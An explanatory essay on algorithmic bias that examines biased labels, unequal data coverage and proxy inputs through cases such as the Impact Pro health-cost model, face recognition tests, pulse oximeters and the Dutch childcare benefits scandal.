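The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrollment. It asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider the program for them. The software calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

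The software treated both groups about equally when judged against that label, but not when judged against health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anemia.

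Both findings hold because Black patients generated lower costs than white patients who were equally ill. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. All of these patients were insured, so lack of coverage can't explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if their care often came late.

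The four-fifths rule would not have caught any of this, because the software selected Black patients about 1.6 times as often as white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. This higher rate does not show that the software favored Black patients, because they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients.

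To estimate how many patients the label had displaced, the researchers simulated replacing a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the next two patients were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure measures the size of the mismatch, but a better model would probably not reach it. The researchers chose the swaps using the conditions patients turned out to have that year, which can't be known in advance, and they never moved a sick white patient up from below the cut-off.

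### What a different label changed

Retraining gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
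|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by only a few percentage points in how much cost or illness they capture, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first model to the last. A hospital comparing products on overall accuracy could easily treat them as interchangeable.

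The product was Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division. The company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", as quoted in Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. That answer would be enough for an insurer forecasting its budget, but it is less adequate for care management. Care management programs are partly meant to save money, but they work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, and they increase spending on routine care. Avoidable cost is therefore a better label even for the financial goal, and using it would have raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

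A harder objection is that the health measure also comes from medical records. A chronic condition counts only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and patients who see doctors less often may get fewer diagnoses. If so, the true gap in illness was probably larger than 4.8 to 3.8. Investigators rarely have a perfect measure of the ideal target, but an imperfect one is still useful if they know the likely direction of its errors.

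The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little of the racial bias in them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among patients with the same scores, picking those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

### What has happened to these models since

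The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The inputs and the training process stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap. The result comes from past data, so it doesn't show how many more patients got help.

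The researchers hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the product, but it is unclear how many hospitals switched to it. The problem also extended beyond one vendor. A Society of Actuaries comparison of the ten most widely used models had judged them all by how well they predicted cost.

New York officials quickly told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. A federal rule followed in 2024. As the text stood in February 2026, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits discrimination through such tools and requires health organizations to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another listed trait. That search covers inputs, but the fault in Impact Pro was in the label. A hospital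 might have had to list the product because it used age and sex, but nothing in the inputs would have indicated a racial disparity.

Federal oversight narrowed in 2026, when the health department issued a final rule eliminating disparate impact as a test of discrimination (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Runquist (2026) argues that the hospital leaders who buy these tools have the most direct leverage over them. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, where Runquist makes this argument, offers sample contract clauses and an equity checklist to use before purchase. A buyer could start by asking the vendor exactly which variable the model predicts.

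### Past decisions as the label

Impact Pro's label recorded something that happened to patients. But when an organization can't observe who would have done well, it often trains a model on its own past choices instead, so the model is trained to reproduce any prejudice in those choices.

St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated its selectors' judgments long before machine learning was common. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, studied the way he and his colleagues screened written applications and wrote a program to imitate them. In 1979 both the program and the selectors graded the applicants, and their results matched 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening. It inferred race from names and places of birth. It could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and it deducted three points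 on average from women.

Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of discrimination. According to Lowry and Macpherson (1988), *A Blot on the Profession*, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex. Other staff had known about the bias and not reported it. One of the two lecturers writes in Collier (2020), *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, that he was told he had brought the school into disrepute and lost any chance of becoming a professor, which may help explain why the others did not report it.

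The school tested the program by comparing it with the selectors, whose judgment was at fault, so the program scored better the more closely it imitated them. The agreement figure doesn't establish Lowry and Macpherson's conclusion that the program only reproduced the selectors' bias and added none of its own, though they may well be right. Disagreement on 5% to 10% of 2,000 applicants would be 100 to 200 people a year, well above the 60 who may have lost interviews. The program could have been noticeably harsher on women or minority applicants than the selectors were and still have passed. To find out whether it amplified their bias, the school would have had to count the disagreements by race and sex.

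Comparing St George's with other schools would not have exposed the problem either, because about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Discrimination at St George's was easier to prove because the rules were in a program that investigators could read.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) shows how a modern model can learn the same kind of bias without any field for sex. The researchers took 1,112 applications to a master's program and treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth. They made biased copies of the scores by adding an average of *b* points for men and subtracting *b* points for women. They then trained models to predict the biased scores from numerical summaries of the application texts.

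They measured the result with a paired test, rewriting each application to present the applicant as a man or as a woman. The models' average preference for the male version closely followed this formula:

preference for men = baseline + 2*b* × *s*

Here *s* is how much the rewriting changes the probability, judged from the summary, that the applicant is a man. The measured value of *s* was 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. A model trained on the original scores slightly preferred women, which gives a baseline of −0.64. With *b* = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 1.82, a preference of about 1.2 points for men. When *b* reached 2.5, the models ranked almost no women in the top fifth of applicants.

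Because the researchers had added the bias themselves, they could check the models against the original scores, which a real admissions office can't do. Models using only 396 criteria chosen with admissions staff predicted the original scores more accurately than models using the full text summaries. But they predicted the biased scores less accurately, so an office with only the biased scores would have wrongly picked a model using the full summaries.

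### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

When a system is trained on enforcement records, the label depends both on what people did and on whether anyone caught them. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 100 offenders, and police detect 60% of the offenders in group A but 30% of those in group B. The records then show 60 offenders in group A and 30 in group B. A model that predicts these records accurately gives group A an average risk of 6% and group B an average risk of 3%, even though 10% of the people in each group offended.

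Now suppose the model predicts the records perfectly, flagging exactly those 60 people and those 30:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, measured on the records | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate, measured on the records | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate, measured on actual offending | 40% | 70% |

Measured against the records, the model makes no errors and satisfies every fairness standard in the COMPAS dispute at once. Further testing on the same records can't reveal the fault, because the records would look identical if group B had only 50 offenders and police detected 60% of them. If *p* is the true rate of offending and *d* is the share of offenders detected, the recorded rate is *p* × *d*. The records contain only this product, which is 3% whether *p* is 10% and *d* is 30%, or *p* is 5% and *d* is 60%. A million more records of the same kind would make the estimate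 of the product more precise but wouldn't separate *p* from *d*.

The false gap comes from unequal label error, not from missing offenders alone. If police detected 45% of the 100 offenders in each group, the records would understate the risk but show 45 offenders in both.

The error disadvantages different groups depending on the offense. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites evidence that enforcement varies for the same behavior in drug dealing and speeding. In Seattle, police concentrated on certain areas and were more likely to arrest Black people who delivered drugs than white people who did. Another study estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that ticketing differed between neighborhoods even after accounting for how much people sped.

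Researchers have often considered arrests for violent crime a safer label, since police have less discretion over them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. They calculated how often an incident led to an arrest:

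| Offense | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

A model trained on arrests for robbery and assault would tend to understate the risk from Black offenders relative to white ones, the opposite of the error with drug arrests. Much of the gap in arrest rates comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in the Nashville area, and within each place the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but we can't tell which from the data.

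They also leave out crimes that nobody reported, don't show which arrests were wrongful, and list most Hispanic people as white. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of race changed size and sometimes direction depending on which incidents they included. Applying one correction factor from this study to every arrest record would be a mistake.

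The COMPAS figures have the same weakness. The gap in actual reoffending could be larger or smaller than the gap in new arrests, and neither ProPublica's error rates nor Northpointe's can show which. Any label that depends on someone deciding to look has this problem, including the "investigation-worthy" label in Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model. The problem can get worse if police use predictions to decide where to patrol, because those patrols produce the next arrests.

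### Getting evidence from outside the label

Common technical repairs can fail when the label is wrong. In a simulated lending example, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that forcing a model to meet fairness standards didn't work when those standards relied on the biased label. Removing the protected trait from the inputs did work, but only because nothing else in the simulation was related to group membership.

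Giving the model more information can also make it worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. The person in that neighborhood probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighborhood has little effect on behavior, that person is also less likely to offend again, yet more likely to be arrested again. In that case, a model that uses neighborhood will predict arrests more accurately but offending less accurately.

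The same researchers tested this idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data from the Impact Pro study. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with only the 128 that described current health. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Leaving out past spending and demographic details partly corrected for the bad label. But deciding which inputs to drop requires some knowledge, or at least a defensible assumption, about how they relate to the true outcome.

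Software can help with the search. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool called AEquity on the hospital cost problem and reported that it could identify the least biased of three labels using data from only 1,024 patients, though someone still had to supply the three labels. Other methods look for labels that disagree with a model's predictions. Investigators most need these methods when the model has learned the systematic errors in the labels, but *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found, in tests on images, that the methods become less sensitive in that case.

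The most direct check is to measure the true outcome for a small random sample, with equal effort in each group. Suppose investigators thoroughly examined 500 randomly chosen people from each group of 1,000 in the earlier example. They would expect to find about 50 offenders in each sample, of whom the existing records would list about 30 in group A and 15 in group B. They could then estimate the rates of offending and detection separately, which they can't do from the records alone.

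## Checking whom the data cover and how well

Even with the right label, a model can predict badly for one group because of the records it learned from. The records may include too few people from that group, describe them less accurately than everyone else, or come from a different population than the one the organization now makes decisions about. Adding more records of the same kind fixes only a shortage of examples.

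Suppose Dolores Quinn's group accounts for 3% of her bank's 80,000 files, or 2,400 people, and 40 of them match her on income, debts and time in the job. If the true default rate for such people is 10%, the rate in those 40 files will typically be off by about 5 percentage points (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9/40). For a majority applicant with 1,300 comparable files, the error will typically be less than 1 point. Four times as many files would halve either error. Training also favors the majority's patterns. If long service in one job predicts repayment for most borrowers but not for Quinn's group, the model will tend to count it in everyone's favor. More files from her group reduce this error too, provided the inputs indicate when a different pattern applies.

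Now suppose the bank has plenty of files on cleaners but records their incomes badly, because many have second jobs that pay cash. If V is the variance of true incomes and E is the variance of random recording errors, on average only V/(V + E) of a recorded difference from the group's average is real. If V and E are equal, a cleaner whose recorded income is $10,000 above average probably earns about $5,000 above average. A million extra files with the same errors would let the bank estimate that fraction very precisely, but wouldn't show which cleaners earn more than the bank has recorded.

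The bank could also have plenty of accurate files, but from city branches, while it now lends in farming towns where income arrives once a year. Three late payments in spring mean something different there than in the city. The bank needs repayment records from those towns, not more city files.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) suggests a way to tell a shortage of examples from poor measurement. The investigator retrains the model on a quarter, a half and then all of a group's records, and tests each version on people left out of training. If the error is still falling when all the records are in use, more records would probably help. If it has leveled off above the other group's error, the inputs are probably too poor. The test can't detect a change of population, because the people left out come from the same files as the training records. To detect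 one, the investigator needs recent cases from the place where the system is used.

### Early evidence from face analysis

The best-known evidence on under-representation comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Microsoft's program misclassified 6.3% of all the faces, but none of the lighter-skinned men and 20.8% of the darker-skinned women. IBM's misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned people made up 86% of one standard test collection, so a vendor testing on it could easily have missed the problem.

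A year later, Raji and Buolamwini reported in *Actionable Auditing* that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft and 17% at IBM. Such a quick improvement is consistent with the errors having come from a shortage of examples, but it doesn't prove this, because Microsoft had both added training data and changed its classifier.

### Matching one face against one, or against a million

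Recognizing a person is a different task from guessing their sex. In one-to-one verification, a system compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In a gallery search, the system compares one photograph, called the probe, with a collection, as police do with an image from a security camera. Both methods calculate a similarity score and apply a cut-off. A false match occurs when photographs of different people score above the cut-off, and a missed match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it.

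The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition systems. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a system normally applies one cut-off to everyone because it can't adjust the cut-off to the person in the submitted photo. A missed match on a phone usually means the owner has to try again. When a system searches a database of faces, a false match puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny, as NIST's Patrick Grother explains in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US as of March 2026, mostly of Black people.

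Suppose police search for someone who is not in the gallery, and the gallery holds a million photographs of people from the same group as that person:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate per comparison | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Comparisons the system gets right | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| Expected false candidates per search | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one false candidate | 63% | over 99.99% |

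Each search for someone in group B produces ten times as many false candidates as a search for someone in group A, even though the second row looks excellent for both groups. If group B accounts for 5% of searches, the average over all searches is 1.45 false candidates, which is close to group A's figure and hides most of the gap. A vendor who reports only how often the system finds people who are in the gallery hides all of the gap, because that figure leaves out false matches.

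The make-up of the gallery also affects how many false matches each group gets. NIST gives the example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which women falsely match each other at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and men at 1 in 10 million. A thousand searches for women who are not in the gallery then produce about 200 false positives, while a thousand such searches for men produce about 8. If police have arrested one group more often, its members will fill more of a gallery of arrest photographs and get more false matches, even if the algorithm is equally good at telling everyone apart.

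This arithmetic assumes that the algorithm compares the probe with each photograph separately. Some algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery or use a search index, which can keep false positives from increasing with the gallery's size. These algorithms need their own tests, because one-to-one results don't predict how they behave.

### What NIST has found since 2019

*Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), NIST's first large study of how face recognition errors differ between demographic groups, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from US government databases. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. False positives were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans.

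The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* objects that the false match rates were tiny, whatever the ratios between groups. It notes that nearly all the comparisons between countries had rates below 1%, and cites one algorithm with a rate of 0.025% for Black men. That rate may be good enough to unlock a phone, but at the same cut-off, a search of a million photographs of Black men would return about 250 wrong ones. A police force would use a stricter cut-off, which reduces false matches for everyone but doesn't by itself make the rates equal across groups.

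NIST's more recent results still show gaps. In one example from its December 2025 guide, a one-to-one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. In the gallery searches NIST highlights, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. These ratios partly reflect how many women from each region were in the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 East European and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each rate by the number of women from that region reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold, but raises the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold.

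Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports that one algorithm returned a false match in 1 of every 16 searches for East Asian women, at a cut-off meant to allow 1 in 500. Grother also says that a leading algorithm will find the right person in a gallery essentially every time if the stored photograph is reasonably recent and the search photograph is clear. These findings are compatible because they concern different errors, false matches and missed matches. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that demographic gaps persisted in September's one-to-one results.

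The false matches probably result from how the algorithms were trained. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that they occur even with excellent photographs, and that too few images of a group in the training data can produce them. Consistent with this, some algorithms from Asian developers in the 2019 study had no large gap between Asian and white faces in one-to-one matching. Large gaps aren't inevitable. In another of NIST's gallery examples, false positive rates stay within three times the rate for East European women.

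Missed matches depend much more on the photograph, so they are closer to a measurement fault. A badly lit picture of a dark-skinned person loses detail, and a camera at the wrong height photographs a tall person's face at an angle. Training on more faces can help an algorithm handle such pictures better, but it can't recover detail that the camera never captured. Age also matters. In one test Grother describes, the algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored photograph dated from their early teens and the probe was taken ten years later.

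### Tests of British police systems

British police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm they use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the algorithm returned a match in over 99% of searches when the right person was among the photographs searched, but that "in a limited set of circumstances" it was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results.

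The NPL's own figures are much starker. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, reports false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery would produce wrong candidates in 4 searches if all the people were white, 400 if all were Asian and 550 if all were Black.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the NPL measured these rates at a lower cut-off setting, so they may not describe a typical police search. But police have a say in the setting. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias came to light more than a year before the government admitted it, and that police forces then successfully opposed a measure that reduced the bias because it produced fewer potential suspects.

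The government has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) describes settings at which the new algorithm is highly accurate and has no significant demographic variation. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) reports that in November 2026 police inspectors still found bias in the algorithm behind these searches.

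The results for live recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, look better. The NPL examined group differences in a Corsight algorithm at cut-offs of 63, 55 and 50. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* says the differences were not statistically significant at 55 and 63, but does not say this for 50. Even at the higher cut-offs, the test could have missed a real difference, because false matches are rare. If the true rates are 1 in 1,000 for one group and 3 in 1,000 for another, a test with 1,000 people from each will produce about one false match in the first group and three in the second. That difference is far too small to be statistically significant, even though the second group faces three times the risk.

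Street trials have the same limitation. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match. This is good evidence of a low average error rate, but a single error can't show how the rate differs between groups. Essex Police had paused their live facial recognition system by March 2026 over possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026).

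A developer usually recommends a cut-off after testing on its own collection of faces. If a police force's searches include a larger share of people from a group with a high false match rate, the force will get more false positives than the developer predicted. NIST advises setting the cut-off for the group with the highest rate. The force's photographs may also differ from those in the test. The inspectors found officers uploading blurred probes, and Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes many custody photographs as too poor for effective matching. Poor images reliably cause missed matches, but NIST says they can widen or narrow the gap in false matches, depending on the algorithm, so a force has to test the system on its own images.

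### When the instrument is less accurate for one group

Pulse oximeters are a clearer case of unequal measurement. The device clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the correction for it is imperfect. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken at nearly the same time. At one hospital, when the oximeter showed an apparently safe 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

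A model that uses these readings to predict which patients will deteriorate will reproduce their error. Suppose the device reads 3 points too high for darker-skinned patients, and the model raises an alarm when the reading falls below 92%. The alarm will go off for a lighter-skinned patient when the true level falls below 92%, but for a darker-skinned patient only when it falls below 89%. Collecting ten times as many readings from darker-skinned patients would not fix this, because those readings would also be 3 points too high.

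With enough arterial tests and a record of skin tone, the hospital could estimate a steady 3-point error and subtract it. Correcting by race instead would be wrong for many individuals, because race is a crude substitute for skin tone. Random error is harder to correct, because no adjustment can recover a patient's true level from a noisy reading.

The problem may have gone undetected at an earlier stage because oximeters were tested on too few people. In 2013, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration allowed manufacturers to test an oximeter on as few as ten people, two of them with dark skin. In January 2025, the agency proposed testing on much larger and more varied groups.

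### Missed disease on chest X-rays

*Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets* (Larrazabal and colleagues, 2020) isolated the effect of having too few examples. The researchers trained chest X-ray models on sets of images with different proportions of men and women. Models performed worse on whichever sex was scarce in training, while those trained on balanced sets performed well on both.

With ordinary hospital data, the faults are harder to separate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs*, trained models on three large public collections of X-rays. Among patients whose records showed disease, the models reported "no finding" more often for women and patients under 20. In the collection that recorded race and insurance, they also did so more often for Black patients, Hispanic patients and people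 on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The models often missed disease even more frequently in patients who belonged to two of these groups. A hospital that used such a model to decide whose X-rays could wait would delay these patients' care most.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the test data could explain part of the gap, because the groups differed in age and in how common each disease was, and the labels contained errors. To see how such a gap can arise, suppose a model misses 30% of mild disease and 10% of severe disease, regardless of group. If 80% of the sick patients in group A have severe disease, the model misses 14% of them. If only half of those in group B have severe disease, it misses 20%. The gap is 6 points, although the model treats identical X-rays the same way.

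Glocker and colleagues tested this explanation in *Algorithmic Encoding of Protected Characteristics in Chest X-ray Disease Detection Models* (2023). They resampled the test patients so that the groups were more alike in age and disease, and part of the gap disappeared. This weakens the original finding as evidence that the models read some groups' X-rays worse. The finding is still a good reason not to deploy the models, because a hospital has to treat whoever comes in, and more patients in group B would go home undiagnosed.

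The labels could also hide part of the problem, as missed diagnoses could in the Impact Pro study. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, so when the radiologist and the model both miss a disease, the model's answer is counted as correct. A hospital could find out how often this happens by having several radiologists reread a random sample of X-rays from each group.

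## Checking which inputs stand in for a protected trait

A model that isn't given race or sex as an input can still discriminate, because proxy inputs can carry the same information. Few organizations give a model either trait, and many wrongly present this as proof that the model can't discriminate. Suppose 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in one district, and a bank's model refuses everyone who lives there. The model then refuses 80% of group B and 20% of group A without any data on who belongs to which group.

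Real models are rarely this crude, but the same arithmetic applies. If the model refuses 30% of applicants from Northside and 10% of those from elsewhere, it refuses 26% of group B and 14% of group A. The 12-point gap is the difference between the shares of each group living in Northside (60 points) multiplied by the difference in refusal rates between Northside and elsewhere (20 points).

### Why deleting the trait leaves a gap

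Suppose the two groups are the same size and equally likely to repay, but the bank's records wrongly put group B's default rate 10 points higher. A model with group membership as an input will add 10 points of risk to every member of group B. The developer deletes that input and retrains the model. Northside's residents are 80% group B, so their recorded default rate is 8 points too high. Elsewhere only 20% of residents belong to group B, and the rate is 2 points too high. The new model learns these errors from the address:

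| Points of undeserved risk | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership is an input | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleted: Northside residents | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Deleted: everyone else | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deleted: average for the whole group | 3.2 | 6.8 | 3.6 |

Deleting the trait removes about two-thirds of the gap, partly by adding 8 points to the risk scores of group A members who live in Northside. If 95% of group B and 5% of group A lived in Northside, 8.1 of the gap's 10 points would remain. For groups of equal size, the share of the gap that remains is (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is both the share of group B living in Northside and the share of group A living outside it.

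Most models have many such inputs, and weak ones add up. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a model uses five facts that are each twice as common in group B as in group A and unrelated to one another within each group. Someone with all five has a 97% chance of belonging to group B (odds of 32 to 1). Deleting one input lowers that chance only to 94%.

Deleting an input can also make predictions less fair. COMPAS overstated women's risk relative to men's, and a model can't correct that kind of error without some information about sex.

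### How to look for proxies

An investigator can train a second model to predict group membership from the deployed model's inputs, then test it on people left out of training. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the second model scores a random member of group B above a random member of group A, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the Northside example, the address alone gives an AUC of 0.80.

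A high AUC shows that the inputs contain information about the protected trait, but not that the deployed model uses it. A low AUC doesn't rule out a proxy, because some inputs identify only a few people, but almost perfectly. If 5% of Black applicants and no white applicants list a historically Black college, that input has an AUC of only 0.525, yet a model could use it to reject all of those applicants.

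To find out which inputs affect the decisions, the investigator can remove them one at a time, retrain the model and measure the gap again. In this invented example, each version of a bank's model refuses 1,000 of the same 10,000 past borrowers, 600 of whom defaulted:

| Inputs removed | Gap in refusal rates | Defaulters refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 points | 300 |
| Postal code | 11 points | 299 |
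| Branch | 11 points | 298 |
| Postal code and branch | 5 points | 295 |
| Income | 9 points | 230 |

Removing both postal code and branch cuts the gap by 7 points and adds five loans that default. Removing only one has little effect because the other provides much of the same information. A rejected applicant could present the result of removing both as the less harmful alternative required under US law. Removing income reduces the gap by less and adds 70 loans that default.

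The investigator can also compare applicants from the two groups who are similar on a factor that the bank has good reason to consider, such as income. Suppose 60% of group B and 30% of group A have low incomes, and the model refuses 40% of low-income applicants and 10% of high-income applicants in both groups. It will refuse 28% of group B and 19% of group A, and income accounts for the whole 9-point gap. If the model refused more of group B within each income band, the investigator would have to look for another cause.

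This comparison can make almost any model look fair if the bank chooses which factor to control for. The model that refuses everyone in Northside treats both groups identically within each district, so a bank that controlled for address would find no disparity. Someone has to justify the factor as a reason for the decision before using it to explain the gap.

### When a correlated input is a fair predictor

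Almost every useful input is related to some protected trait. Income differs by race and sex, and years of experience differ by age. A lender that dropped every such input would have few useful inputs left and would make more loans that borrowers couldn't repay, which hurts the borrowers too. Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that excluding protected traits and their proxies can harm the people the exclusion is meant to protect.

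One way to separate a real predictor from a stand-in is to check whether the input still predicts the outcome within each group. In the example with the faulty records, address predicts nothing within either group. The model gave it weight only because it revealed group membership. Income would probably predict default within both groups. But the test relies on an accurate label. If the label comes from arrest records, a neighborhood input can pass even though it only reflects where police patrol.

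An input can pass this test and still be objectionable. A careful borrower in Northside is penalized for her neighbors' defaults even if the neighborhood average is correct. Past discrimination may also have caused the difference that the input measures, as when an employer underpaid someone for years and a lender now refuses her because of her low income.

In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), Amnesty International calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. It argues that these systems select people "based primarily on statistical, aggregate or group probabilities" rather than on anything they did, and that no technical fix can fully remove the bias in the data. Supporters say profiling makes decisions more consistent and directs scarce investigators to where they are most useful.

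Amnesty International's objection is strongest against inputs that describe whom a person lives near or resembles, and weaker against a record of the person's own missed payments. It also applies to an official's hunch, which relies on group probabilities less openly. Selecting people at random for investigation avoids the objection. How much an agency would lose by doing so depends on how well its model works, and Amnesty found very little published evidence that these models are effective.

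### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits system

Sometimes the protected trait is itself an input, so no search for proxies is necessary. The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of fraud or error, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being told why the model had picked them. Because of small mistakes, many parents then had to repay everything they had received. The authorities wrongly accused thousands of families, most of them from migrant backgrounds, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021, as Global Voices' *Undertones* recounts.

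Legal residence affects who may receive the benefit, but officials can check it directly without treating every foreigner as a greater fraud risk. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

Removing the input was clearly right, but it could not have prevented all of the harm. Officials also selected people by nationality without the model. After suspecting 120 to 150 Ghanaian citizens of fraud, they investigated all of the roughly 6,000 Ghanaian applicants. The rule that a small error could cost a family its entire benefit wasn't part of the model either.

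### Language, impressions and the word "women's"

Rotterdam's model for detecting welfare fraud had no input for ethnicity, but it used language ability, and it used age, sex and marital status directly. The city gave the model's code to journalists from Lighthouse Reports and Follow the Money and accidentally included the training data, which let them change one answer at a time and recalculate the score. According to Global Voices, the traits that marked a person as a fraud risk included being a woman, being a parent, being in one's twenties or thirties, and speaking several languages.

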